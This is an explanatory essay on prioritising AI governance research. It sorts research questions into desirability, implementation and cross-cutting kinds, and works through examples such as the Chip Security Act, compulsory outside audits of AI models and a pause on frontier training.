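# How to prioritise AI governance research: whether to act, how to act, and the uncertainties behind both

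## What AI governance researchers study and the three kinds of question

AI governance is the set of norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, together with the work of improving them. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, likewise includes both the institutions and the policy and research efforts "to make it go well". An earlier research agenda with the same main title (Dafoe 2018) distinguishes governance research, which studies the institutions and settings in which people build and use AI, from safety research, which studies the technical question of how to build it. Despite this distinction, many governance questions have technical answers.

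Most of this research aims to inform somebody's decision, so it helps to define terms strictly. An action is something a named decision-maker could do, and a decision-maker is the person or body with the power to do it. "Congress requires AI developers to submit to outside audits" describes an action, but "the world should slow AI down" does not, because it doesn't specify who would act. *Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, counts as "key actors" all those whose decisions will significantly shape the outcomes from advanced AI, either directly or by strongly affecting what others decide. Key actors can therefore include legislators, standards bodies, journalists and campaigners as well as the companies. The review also lists a model by the researcher Jade Leung, which separates the people who develop and deploy AI from the people who shape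 the laboratory, the legislature and the market around them.

AI governance researchers work at university centres, think tanks, government institutes, AI companies and advocacy groups. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted 49 organisations doing non-technical AI safety work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. Together they had about 500 full-time equivalents, a number growing by roughly 30% a year. If that growth held, the total stood near 650 by the autumn of 2026. The figure is rough because staff numbers were estimated from the organisations' websites, and it includes much work other than research. In one version of the underlying table, which adds up to 489 full-time equivalents, bodies in the "research" category account for only 161, while the European AI Office accounts for 50 and the campaign group Pause AI for 20. (The Centre for the Governance of AI,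 a research organisation with 40, is listed under "governance".) The count also leaves out academics who study AI policy at institutions that do not describe themselves as AI safety organisations. More than 300 people listed AI governance as a field of interest on Google Scholar in 2025, up from 45 in 2022. A few hundred full-time researchers is probably the right order of magnitude. The often-repeated figure of 60 is a guess from 2022 that covered only people motivated by AI's very long-term effects.

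There is a lot for a few hundred people to study. Dafoe warned readers that the 2018 agenda could feel like a "firehose" of questions. Maas estimates that his review, which has nearly 800 notes, captures at most 70% of the work on many of its topics. Anyone choosing what to work on next needs a way to tell the questions apart.

### One rule, three kinds of question

One example is a rule that AI chips must report their location. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some means of verifying where exported chips are. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), a news item on the senator's website, reported that the bill was likely to enter the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. It was still under consideration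 there in mid-November, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Whether the rule would do good is a desirability question, meaning a question about whether someone should take an action, given its likely effects and the values at stake. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, thinks it would. The group argues that the office that controls US exports must now either restrict sales broadly, which drives buyers to Chinese chips, or approve more sales and lose many chips to smugglers. It argues that location checks would let the office approve more sales and lose fewer chips. Opponents fear that the same machinery would give someone a back door or a remote off-switch. The group's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms", but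 the clause it quotes only prevents the law from being read as requiring a kill switch, and does not ban one. The dispute is partly about facts, such as how far smuggling would fall and what foreign buyers would do, and partly about how much weight to give security against trade and the privacy of lawful owners. Desirability questions nearly always involve both facts and values, and data on smuggling can't settle how to weigh the values.

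Implementation questions concern how to carry out an action, including its legal form, technical tools, cost, enforcement and timing. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among location signals, on-site audits and other mechanisms, and gives it up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, and that an owner who can predict an audit can move incriminating hardware beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point requires little. Feasibility is also disputed. According to Newsroom America, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association,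 had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

A cross-cutting uncertainty is an unknown whose answer would change the case for several actions at once. One example is whether compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, will still limit AI progress in five years. Dafoe's 2018 agenda treats compute as one input to AI progress, alongside talent, data and time. If by 2031 a company could build a leading model on chips too ordinary for anyone to control, knowing where the controlled chips are would be much less useful. So would export controls in general, operating licences for large stocks of chips, and a treaty capping the compute that anyone may use, all options in Maas's review.

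Whether a question is about desirability or implementation depends on whose decision it informs. The choice between location signals and audits is an implementation question for Congress, which can pass the bill without settling it. The same choice is a desirability question for the Commerce Department, which would have to make it, and it raises further implementation questions. This is why it is useful to name the decision-maker first.

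The answers also affect one another. If the Semiconductor Industry Association is right that the mandates cannot be met, the rule does no good, and a finding about implementation has settled a question about desirability. The questions are still worth separating, mainly because they call for different evidence and mostly for different people. A chip engineer and an export lawyer can say whether an audit clause would hold up, but neither has special authority on whether the United States should deny China chips. Separating the questions can also save work, because if a researcher shows that a rule would do harm even if it worked perfectly, nobody needs to work out how to implement it.

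Whether a question bears on "several actions" is a matter of degree, and some questions are borderline. The number of chips that smugglers now move matters for the location rule and most other export measures, but not for whether Congress should require audits of AI developers. A workable test is whether people would still want the answer if the action were no longer being considered. If the location rule were dropped, hardly anyone would care how often its auditors should visit, but many people would still want to know about compute.

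### How published maps divide the field

The better-known overviews of AI governance research categorise it by other criteria, and the same word can mean different things in different overviews.

Sam Clarke, whose classifications of the field Maas cites, arranged its work on a spectrum from foundational to applied. Strategy research, at the foundational end, looks for high-level goals that would clearly improve the outcome if achieved. Knowing such goals is called strategic clarity. Tactics research looks for plans to achieve those goals. Policy development turns a plan into a specific, fully worded request that an official could act on. Advocacy takes the request to the right person at the right time, and in implementation, civil servants or company staff carry it out. Field-building, which means recruiting and training more people, doesn't fit on the spectrum.

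The foundational end of this spectrum overlaps heavily with cross-cutting uncertainties. One of Clarke's examples is when transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on society comparable to that of the industrial revolution, will arrive. If it is close, slowly building up a large body of experts looks like a poor plan. Policy development, likewise, consists mostly of implementation questions, because a loophole in the drafting can make a regulation useless. Questions of desirability, however, arise at every stage of Clarke's spectrum, from goal to plan to policy. A plan can serve an excellent goal and still do damage, for instance by blocking a better policy later, a danger Clarke mentions. Researchers who check desirability only when they choose the goal will miss this.

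The three kinds of question differ from the spectrum in two other ways that matter in practice. First, "implementation" on the spectrum is something officials do, whereas a researcher can answer an implementation question years before any official acts. Second, Clarke includes exploratory strategy research, such as studying China's industrial policy in the expectation that it will help with important questions not yet identified. Such work is hard to classify by which actions its answers would change, so a researcher who adopts the three kinds will tend to undervalue it.

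Maas sorts the literature by what it delivers. In problem-clarifying work, researchers study how AI will develop, who will deploy it, and what conditions governments will face. These features of the world, which Maas calls strategic parameters, determine what sort of challenge AI poses. In option-identifying work, researchers map the key actors, the tools (or "levers") each can use to shape AI, and how outsiders might influence those actors. In prescriptive work, they argue for priorities and make proposals.

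Problem-clarifying work matches cross-cutting uncertainties almost exactly, since Maas picks out strategic parameters because they determine which interventions are appropriate or viable. The exception is research on the principles of ideal governance, which the review classes as problem-clarifying but which mostly serves desirability questions. Option-identifying work comes before all three kinds of question, because it lists the actions and decision-makers that the questions are about. The main difference between the two classifications is in prescriptive work. A proposal to license AI developers normally argues that a government should do it and sets out how in the same document, so Maas has no reason to separate the two. Somebody deciding what to research next does, because a field can easily have forty pages on the design of a licensing office and two paragraphs on whether licensing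 beats the alternatives, or the reverse, and a single "prescriptive" heading hides that imbalance. Maas did notice a different imbalance, in that the organised literature on the nature of the problem was much fuller in 2023 than the literature drafting concrete proposals.

Dafoe's 2018 agenda divides the field by subject into three clusters and compares them to aspects of building a city. The technical landscape covers what AI could do, how fast it is advancing and how hard it is to make safe, and corresponds to the price and strength of steel. AI politics covers the behaviour of firms, governments and publics, including the danger of an international race, and corresponds to the rival aims of developers, residents and businesses. Ideal governance covers the values and institutions people would choose if they could cooperate, and corresponds to the master plan. Dafoe's later slides, hosted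 by the Future of Life Institute (2019), add a fourth heading, policy, for translating long-term goals into concrete near-term actions. The addition suggests a gap in the original, which had no obvious place for drafting a particular rule.

A question's subject matter is a poor guide to its role. The agenda's technical cluster includes the question of how far outsiders could observe whether an AI system is safe. It is there because agreements that depend on outside verification cannot work without an answer. For a government negotiating such an agreement, it is therefore an implementation question, even though it sounds like a general scientific unknown. In the ideal governance cluster, the work on values bears on desirability, while much of the work on institutional mechanisms bears on implementation. The clusters are most useful for finding collaborators, which fits Dafoe's description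 of them as areas within which researchers are likely to talk to each other more.

The 2018 agenda does not rank its questions. It advises researchers to prefer questions that are important, tractable and neglected, and for which they have a comparative advantage and some enthusiasm. It also offers a simpler rule of thumb, which is to begin with whatever interests you most and "start furiously working". That advice is odd if the purpose of research is to find answers, but it makes more sense on the account of research that Dafoe published two years later.

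### How research reaches a decision

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020), an essay that shares its main title with the agenda and the handbook chapter, sets out what it calls an asset-decision model. In this model, research done now supplies assets that help people with power make important decisions well later. These people include AI researchers, activists, chief executives, generals, diplomats and heads of state. The assets include technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared perception of the risks, a more cooperative outlook, competent advisers, and the credibility and connections that get an adviser heard.

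The essay then describes two views of which assets count. On the product model, research is valuable for its written answers to specific questions. Vaccine research during the COVID-19 pandemic fits this model well because everyone knew what the finished product was for. On the field-building model, most of the value comes from how the work changes the researchers and their field. Researchers become more competent, gain authority and draw in expertise from other disciplines, and junior researchers get training and jobs. Dafoe estimated that the written product accounts for about a fifth of the value of AI governance research, and the other assets for "perhaps ~80%". For AI safety research, the essay put the product's share higher, but still below half.

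The argument for this rests mainly on the history of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard to foresee the need for international control. When governments tried to arrange that control in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe, the institutional details of the United Nations and the personalities of a few men. No plan from the 1930s could have allowed for all that. Dafoe thinks experts could have helped if they knew the subject, could adapt to the situation and were trusted by the people involved. Dafoe predicts that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail", though writing one remains good preparation.

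The two models can rank the same projects differently. For example, a funder might have money for only one of two projects. The first is a memo by an experienced export lawyer on the audit clause in the chip bill. To use invented numbers, it is worth 10 units as an answer and 3 for everything else, since the lawyer is already trained and connected. The second is a young political scientist's study of how nuclear inspectors won access to sites, worth 4 as an answer and 12 for everything else. The memo ranks higher under the product model, 10 to 4, but the study ranks higher when all the assets are counted, 16 to 13. The 80% figure does not by itself overturn a ranking based on products. If better answers always came with proportionally better training and reputation, both models would put every project in the same order. The rankings differ only when the other assets vary independently of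 the quality of the answer, as they do between a veteran and a beginner.

Dafoe partly concedes this, saying that the best way to build the field may still be to focus on producing good research, much as governments award science grants on the merit of the research but justify them by the trained people and spin-off companies that result. So research quality still matters under the field-building model. But the model is a reason to favour, at the margin, beginners over veterans and newcomers from other disciplines over people who already know the literature. It also makes the choice of topic less critical, which may be why the 2018 agenda could be so flexible about it.

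The 80% figure is one person's estimate, with no data behind it, from a researcher at an institute whose work included building the field. The essay points out that the product model suits researchers who need a concrete story for a grant application, but the field-building model is just as convenient for research centres that want to grow. The estimate also dates from 2020, when the field was much smaller and each additional competent person presumably made more difference. Dafoe added a qualification that has become more important since then, which is that the product model fits better as a problem becomes clearer and more urgent and needs a written solution. The audit clause in the chip bill is such a problem, because it has a text, a deadline and a department that would have to write the rule. The product model fits the future importance of compute much less well. No single paper will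 settle that question, and the evidence will keep changing, so people who can reinterpret it are more useful than any one report.

Even the chip bill does not fit the product model completely. The most informative public evidence on whether Nvidia could meet the bill's requirements came from technical discussions between the company's representatives and a member of the House science committee. According to Foster, the representatives never put any of it in writing.

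## How to list possible actions and sort the research questions

A question's kind depends on whose decision it informs, so sorting has to begin with the decisions. Researchers first name the decision-makers, then list what each of them could do. Third, they write down the questions that need answers before someone can decide well about each action. Fourth, they sort those questions into the three kinds. Most mistakes happen in the first two steps, but researchers usually notice them only in the fourth, when a question doesn't fit any of the three kinds.

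*Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, lists the relevant actors by group, such as states or AI companies. A group is usually too broad to be a decision-maker. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who commented on the essay, suggests picking one person, because the researcher can then ask that person whether the work was informative. Stein-Perlman agrees only in part, arguing that people often misjudge what they most need to know and don't always act well on what they learn. A reasonable compromise is to name an office, such as the Secretary of Commerce, and consult whoever holds it without letting that person choose all the questions.

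The list should include the officials who carry out a law as well as the legislators who pass it. In 2025, California passed a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices in implementing it will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### Four ways to think of actions

Stein-Perlman describes ten ways of framing strategy, four of which are useful for generating actions. Another, nearcasting, assumes that powerful AI arrives in a world much like today's, and is more a way of studying the future. The four lead to different lists of actions even for the same topic, in this case outside checks on AI models.

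The standard approach is to work back from a goal. The researcher picks an intermediate goal, which is more specific than "reduce the risk from AI" but less specific than a single policy, and asks who could bring it about. If the goal is for people outside the companies to know what the leading models can do, one obvious action is for Congress to require audits. But the goal may be wrong. Stein-Perlman quotes the grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote that people in the field could not tell which intermediate goals were worth their cost, or even whether they did more good than harm. This approach also overlooks unusual strengths. Stein-Perlman points out that someone with a magical superpower should start from the power and ask how best to use it, rather than choose goals in the ordinary way and then try to apply the power to them.

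Another way to find possible actions is to list what an actor is able to do, rather than working back from a goal. Stein-Perlman calls these actions "affordances" and gives long lists of them for states and for AI companies. States can, for example, regulate, fund research, nationalise companies, share information, sign treaties and attack foreign projects. Companies can merge, publish or withhold research, and voluntarily open themselves to an outside auditor. Reading the state list with audits in mind suggests paying for research into better tests, an action that working back from the goal might miss. But a list of familiar actions leaves out new ones. Katja Grace, also commenting on the essay, guesses that people mostly notice the options they have seen others take. Her example is the 1975 Asilomar Conference, where biologists agreed on limits to genetic engineering research, giving other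 scientists the idea of doing something similar. The lists also include many actions that nobody should take, so they need pruning.

In threat modelling, a researcher traces the steps that would lead to a harm and looks for points where someone could intervene. One threat is that a dangerous model passes its tests. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), list ways this could happen: a developer could give testers a weaker version of the model, make little effort to draw out its dangerous abilities, or leave out key results. The first suggests a rule requiring developers to prove that the model they release is the one auditors examined. A researcher who concentrates on one threat can easily miss the damage a remedy does elsewhere. For example, tight security at an AI company protects its models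 from theft, but Barnett and Scher ask whether it might also be harmful, because rival countries could no longer see what the company was doing.

The last approach is to describe a future in which things have gone well and ask what made it possible. If audits work in 2030, there must be enough competent auditors who don't depend on the companies, so somebody has to accredit them. California has begun to do this with new laws that, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors. Describing success can also expose a shared assumption. People commonly assume that companies will race to build the most capable AI, but Stein-Perlman notes that on some views winning would be bad even for the winner. Companies that believed this would have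 no reason to race, so persuading them of it becomes a candidate action. However, the approach requires agreement on what "going well" means, and it is easy to describe an attractive future without finding anyone who could take the first step towards it.

It is worth using at least two of these approaches, preferably one that starts from aims or dangers and one that starts from what an actor can do.

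### Tests for sorting

After listing possible actions, the researcher writes questions under each one and asks whether knowing the answer would change whether to act, how to act, or the verdict on several actions. To apply these three tests honestly, the researcher writes down two or three plausible answers to each question and, next to each answer, what the decision-maker would then do.

For a law requiring outside audits, "Do auditors find dangers that the developers' own tests miss?" is a desirability question, because Congress has little reason to pass the law if the answer is no. "Should auditors be able to examine a model's internal workings, or only its outputs?" is an implementation question, because the answer will usually change the text of the law without changing whether it is worth passing. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*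 that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Whether that gap will close is a cross-cutting uncertainty, because it also matters for licensing schemes and for any pause that a test result is supposed to trigger.

Some questions pass more than one test, often because they contain two questions and should be split. If a question can't be split and its answer would change the verdict on several actions, it should go with the cross-cutting uncertainties, so that one person can research it for everybody. The remaining questions are best sorted by the evidence needed to answer them.

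Feasibility questions are the hardest to sort, because a finding about implementation can settle whether to act at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule requiring location checks on exported AI chips would bring benefits worth 60. Checks by electronic signal would cost 30, and checks by visiting inspectors would cost 80. If the signals work, the rule has a net benefit of 30. If they don't, inspection is still possible but would produce a net loss of 20, so Congress should drop the rule. If the benefits were worth 100 instead, inspection would still have a net benefit of 20, and the failure of the signals would change only the method. Researchers should therefore list feasibility under implementation, mark the questions whose answers might rule out the action, and get at least a rough answer to those before doing any detailed design.

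The dispute about the Chip Security Act is closer to the second case than the industry's objection suggests. According to Newsroom America, the most demanding method the bill would accept is the "ping", a signal that reveals a chip's location. But the committee text that Rehman quotes requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible at the time, so if pings did not work, the Commerce Department could use another method.

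The fallback would cost more, though. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Jacob Feldgoise described a study of five categories of location check. He and his colleagues asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and judged that only physical inspections and pings currently met all four criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. Whether pings are feasible therefore affects how much the rule would cost, and so may affect whether it is worth having.

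Legislators can also make assessing feasibility part of the action. A June amendment by Representative Huizenga (2026) would have the Commerce Department first assess which mechanisms could reliably detect diverted chips. Congress would then be deciding whether to order a study and act on it, which is much easier to justify.

### Sorting part of a large agenda

Barnett and Scher's agenda is a good place to practise, because it has about 400 questions and groups them by scenario rather than by the decisions they inform. Its four scenarios describe how the world might respond to advanced AI. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use them. In the "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles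 the present, in which private companies are in charge and governments intervene little. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold back because each expects its rivals to sabotage a project that goes too far. A further part, "Understanding the world", contains questions that matter in many scenarios.

The agenda favours the first scenario and calls the other three "reckless and dangerous". It rates the risk of losing control of AI as low in the first scenario, high in the National Project and Light-Touch scenarios, and medium under Threat of Sabotage. These ratings are the authors' own analysis. They rest on the belief that advanced AI is likely to escape human control by default, which the agenda does not argue for at length.

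The table gives shortened versions of twelve questions picked for variety, so its mix of kinds may not match the mix in the whole agenda.

| Question | Part of the agenda | A decision it informs | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the US president halt AI development tomorrow, and under what legal powers? | Off Switch and Halt | President: order a halt | Implementation; may rule the action out |
| How can governments monitor known compute during a halt? | Off Switch and Halt | Governments in a halt agreement: adopt a monitoring system | Implementation |
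| Should a short pause start in the US or everywhere at once? | Off Switch and Halt | Congress: pause American training alone | Desirability (doubtful) |
| How is the compute needed for frontier AI changing? | Off Switch and Halt | Several, including chip controls and a pause | Cross-cutting |
| How far ahead of Chinese companies are American ones? | Off Switch and Halt | Several, including chip controls and a national project | Cross-cutting |
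| Is tight security harmful because it hides AI projects from other countries? | Off Switch and Halt | Congress: require tight security | Desirability |
| When would it be good to restrict the open release of models, and how? | US National Project | Congress: restrict open release | One desirability question and one implementation question |
| What is morally good for the universe? | US National Project | Nearly all | Cross-cutting (doubtful) |
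| Should the US move towards a national project sooner or later? | Light-Touch | President and Congress: create the project | Desirability (doubtful) |
| How can developers guarantee that they release the same model that evaluators tested? | Light-Touch | Congress: require outside audits | Implementation |
| Would world leaders really sabotage rival AI projects? | Threat of Sabotage | Several, including a national project and a monitoring treaty | Cross-cutting (doubtful) |
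| How viable is compute governance? | Understanding the world | Several | Cross-cutting (doubtful) |

For governments that had already agreed to pause, the order in which they did so would be a detail of timing. But Congress could act only on American companies, so for Congress "start in the US" means pausing while others continue, and whether to do that is a question of desirability. Barnett and Scher connect this question to the size of the American lead. With a large lead, American companies could stop and use the time for diplomacy, but with a small one they would probably have to stop together with China.

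Researchers need to settle whether a national project is desirable before they answer the "sooner or later" question. That question also looks like one about timing, but it assumes that the project is worth having at some point, which the authors deny.

What kind of question sabotage raises depends on who is asking. An adviser to a leader who is considering sabotage would ask whether it is desirable. Everyone else has to predict whether others will do it, and the answer affects the case for a national project, the case for a treaty and even where to put data centres.

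The question "How viable is compute governance?" is cross-cutting rather than a feasibility question about one action, because compute governance covers every measure that controls AI by controlling chips. Much of the evidence will still come from studies of particular controls.

The question about what is morally good passes the cross-cutting test more easily than any other in the table. But the authors label it both "not concrete" and not currently tractable, so sorting a question does not show that anyone should work on it. They also label the questions they consider especially important, which together with their sub-questions make up about 40% of the projects, and the questions that people in government or at AI companies are best placed to answer. These labels are worth keeping alongside the three kinds because they help decide later who should do what.

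As with Dafoe's clusters, a question's place in the agenda is a weak guide to what kind of question it is. Two of the clearest cross-cutting uncertainties, the need for compute and the American lead, appear under Off Switch and Halt, though Barnett and Scher mark the need for compute as relevant to every scenario in their table of priority questions. A question's wording can mislead too. How to convince decision-makers that an off switch is a good idea sounds like a question about communication, but answering it properly also means researching whether an off switch is desirable, because Barnett and Scher expect some of the objections to be legitimate and say these may require changing the plan.

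### Three actions and their questions

The next table applies the whole procedure to three actions that American lawmakers have considered. "Frontier developers" are the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI models of their time.

| | Chip location reporting | Compulsory outside audits | Compulsory pause in frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action | Congress orders the Commerce Department to require location checks on exported AI chips | Congress requires frontier developers to let approved outsiders assess their models | Congress forbids training above a set level of capability until a regulator has safety rules in force |
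| Desirability questions | How many fewer chips would reach China? Is that worth the burden on lawful buyers? | Would auditors find dangers that developers miss or hide? Would a pass create false confidence? | Would the risk fall if other countries carried on? What benefits would people lose? |
| Implementation questions | Which checks are hard to fool? Who follows up when a chip is missing? | What may auditors see? Who approves them, and who pays them? | How should the law define the level? How would officials detect secret training? |
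| Cross-cutting: how fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling? | If fast, a small smuggled stock is enough, and the rule achieves less | If fast, there are more developers to audit | If fast, secret training is easier to hide |
| Cross-cutting: how far ahead of China is the US? | A narrow lead makes smuggling matter more | Little effect, unless audits slow developers down | A wide lead gives the US time to pause alone |
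| Cross-cutting: how soon could AI cause a catastrophe? | If soon, checks must start quickly | If soon, there is little time to train auditors | If soon, waiting for better evidence is riskier |

Chip smuggling shows how uncertain the answers to the desirability questions can be. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise warns that nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected. If half does, the true total is twice the detected number, and if 90% does, it is ten times as large. Location checks would deter some smugglers by raising their costs, but he calls the exact amount of deterrence unknowable.

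There is some reason to worry that audits could create false confidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, explains in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very difficult to build. Who pays the auditors also matters. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* likens AI auditors to financial accounting firms, and companies pay the accounting firms that audit them. OpenAI has backed a measure to require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but industry support doesn't settle these questions, because an AI company can favour audits and still want a say in who carries them out.

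The cross-cutting rows can affect all three columns at once. In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group that produced the agenda, published an analysis suggesting that the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do might fall by a factor of as much as 60 a year ("catch-up" progress). At that rate, a model that took 10,000 chips to train could be matched a year later with about 170 of the same chips. Inspectors would be unlikely to miss 10,000 chips but could easily miss 170.

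Answers to cross-cutting questions can also change how to act. Rehman complains that some deadlines in the chip bill fall after Rehman expects advanced AI to arrive. Someone who shared that forecast could support the rule but want a different timetable.

### How sorting goes wrong

The most common mistake is describing an action too vaguely. For example, "chip location reporting" has meant quite different things in the history of a single bill. The *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed pings through a trusted server, but also let an American company periodically certify that all its chips were accounted for, if the Secretary was satisfied with the company's control over them. Pings raise questions about hardware and privacy, while the main question about certification is whether to believe the company.

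"Pause" is even vaguer. The bill summarised in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would stop advanced development until a new federal regulator was running and had established rules and a process for reviewing models. Barnett and Scher's halt would last until there was justified confidence that development could resume without catastrophe, which they think could take decades. The first might last a year or two and the second a generation, so evidence on the costs of one is little help in estimating the costs of the other. A quick check for vagueness is to ask whether two well-informed people could disagree about whether the action had happened.

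Other actions, such as "the world halts AI development", are clear enough, but nobody has the power to take them. Barnett and Scher suggest that the authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of countries, but none of these can command every AI developer. The solution is to break the action into steps that somebody can take, such as the US president proposing negotiations or governments signing a particular text. MIRI has since published a proposed international agreement that would halt dangerous advances while keeping current, safe AI applications available. Researchers can ask specific questions about this proposal, including what happens if some countries refuse to join, which the Technical Governance Team discussed in a separate post.

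Lack of power is different from lack of will. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported in September that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Congress could still pass a pause if its members chose to, so the long odds don't make a pause infeasible for Congress. They do give a campaigner or a funder good reason to wonder whether work on the bill's details will have any effect, and that doubt belongs in the estimate of whether anyone will act on the research.

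Finally, some questions are not tied to any decision. Barnett and Scher ask where the current high-end chip factories are, and whether the "spikiness" of AI abilities (great skill at some tasks, weakness at others) is real. The factory question is easy to link to a decision, because the answer helps estimate how quickly a country could secretly make its own AI chips, and that estimate matters for any agreement to limit them. The spikiness question is harder to link. The answer might change what auditors should test, or how much warning a government would get before a dangerous ability appeared, but somebody has to write that link down before the question can be ranked against the others. Stein-Perlman thinks that learning more about important-seeming features of the future tends to improve strategy even when no particular action is in mind. That is plausible, but almost any question can seem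 important to the person who wants to study it. Questions with no link yet are best kept on a separate, short list, so that nobody mistakes them for cross-cutting uncertainties.

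## How to research whether an action should be taken

Researchers can judge whether an action is desirable by comparing what will happen if the decision-maker takes it with what will happen if they don't. They often leave the second scenario vague. For example, some AI developers will commission outside audits even if Congress doesn't require them, so the benefit of a law requiring audits is only what it adds to these voluntary audits.

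There are four main ways to research the difference an action would make: reasoning back from a goal, measuring the effects of comparable rules, questioning experts in a structured way, and modelling. All four address the factual side of whether the action should be taken, not the values involved.

### Reasoning back from a goal

Researchers can work back from a goal to test a proposed action as well as to find one. They state the desired outcome, list what must be true for it to happen, and check which of those conditions the action would supply. This method requires a clear goal and a good understanding of how the conditions connect, but little data. It produces an argument that other people can challenge step by step, but it doesn't estimate the size of any effect.

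MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), argues that governments should halt AI development early. The goal is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, too soon. Nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous abilities, so a limit set at the expected danger point could come too late. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments need more invasive controls, because they have to restrict how people run it as well as how they train new ones. They also need more invasive controls once AI can do much of the work of AI research, because better algorithms could then make up for restrictions on hardware.

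Someone who thinks tests give adequate warning can accept every step after the claim about prediction and still prefer a halt triggered by a test result. Long arguments are also weaker than they look. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 33%.

The reasons for taking an action are often plausible but untested. In *AI governance and strategy*, a list of possible research projects, Barnard and Robertson give three reasons why better information security at AI companies might matter. Companies that don't fear theft might race less, terrorists and criminals would find it harder to get hold of models, and the United States might keep its lead over China. Barnard and Robertson find all three plausible, but had seen no serious attempt to test them with case studies or historical data.

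### Measuring the effects of comparable rules

Researchers have written many case studies of how governments regulate other industries. But in the same list, Barnard and Robertson complain more broadly that they knew of no statistical work on the average effect of, say, US federal regulation or a new regulatory agency on accident rates. They make the same point about voluntary standards, which they considered the most likely form of AI regulation in the United States. Both were new to the field and were writing while President Biden's executive order on AI was still recent, so they may have missed some studies. Still, they convincingly explain the gap by pointing out that good data are hard to get and that governments rarely introduce rules in a way that creates a natural experiment.

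A case study can show how a rule worked and where it broke down, but usually not how much difference it made, because accidents might have become rarer anyway. The standard remedy is a comparison group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accidents fall from 50 a year to 30 in states that adopt an inspection rule, and from 50 to 40 in similar states that don't. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the rule prevented about 10 accidents a year rather than 20. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

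Kreitmeir and Raschky studied the causal effects of an AI rule, Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they compared the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. In a later paper covering more than 36,000 programmers, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. One causal study is a weak basis for a law if two studies of the same ban by the same researchers can produce such different headline findings.

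Neither paper measured the ban's effect on privacy, which was the regulator's main concern. A rule's downsides tend to show up quickly in data that companies already collect, while its benefits are the harms it prevents. This imbalance is worst for catastrophes, because there is no existing accident rate that a rule could reduce. A researcher who relies only on measured effects will therefore tend to underrate rules against rare disasters.

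Comparisons can also mislead when adopting a rule is voluntary. Few countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Barnard and Robertson point out that countries that wanted them, such as India, Pakistan and Israel, didn't ratify it. Comparing members with non-members would overstate the treaty's effect, because many members would have shown restraint anyway. An AI treaty that only cautious countries joined would look effective for the same reason.

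### Structured expert judgement

When there is nothing comparable to measure, researchers can ask experts. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) is an early example. It reports a survey on what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. In spring 2023, the researchers invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. Respondents rated 50 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

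On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement and only 4.6% disagreed. For several practices, including outside audits of models and risk assessments before release, 98% agreed. Only 16.2% disagreed with even the least popular statement, that companies should avoid sudden jumps in capability. Respondents from AI companies agreed more on average than those from universities or civil society.

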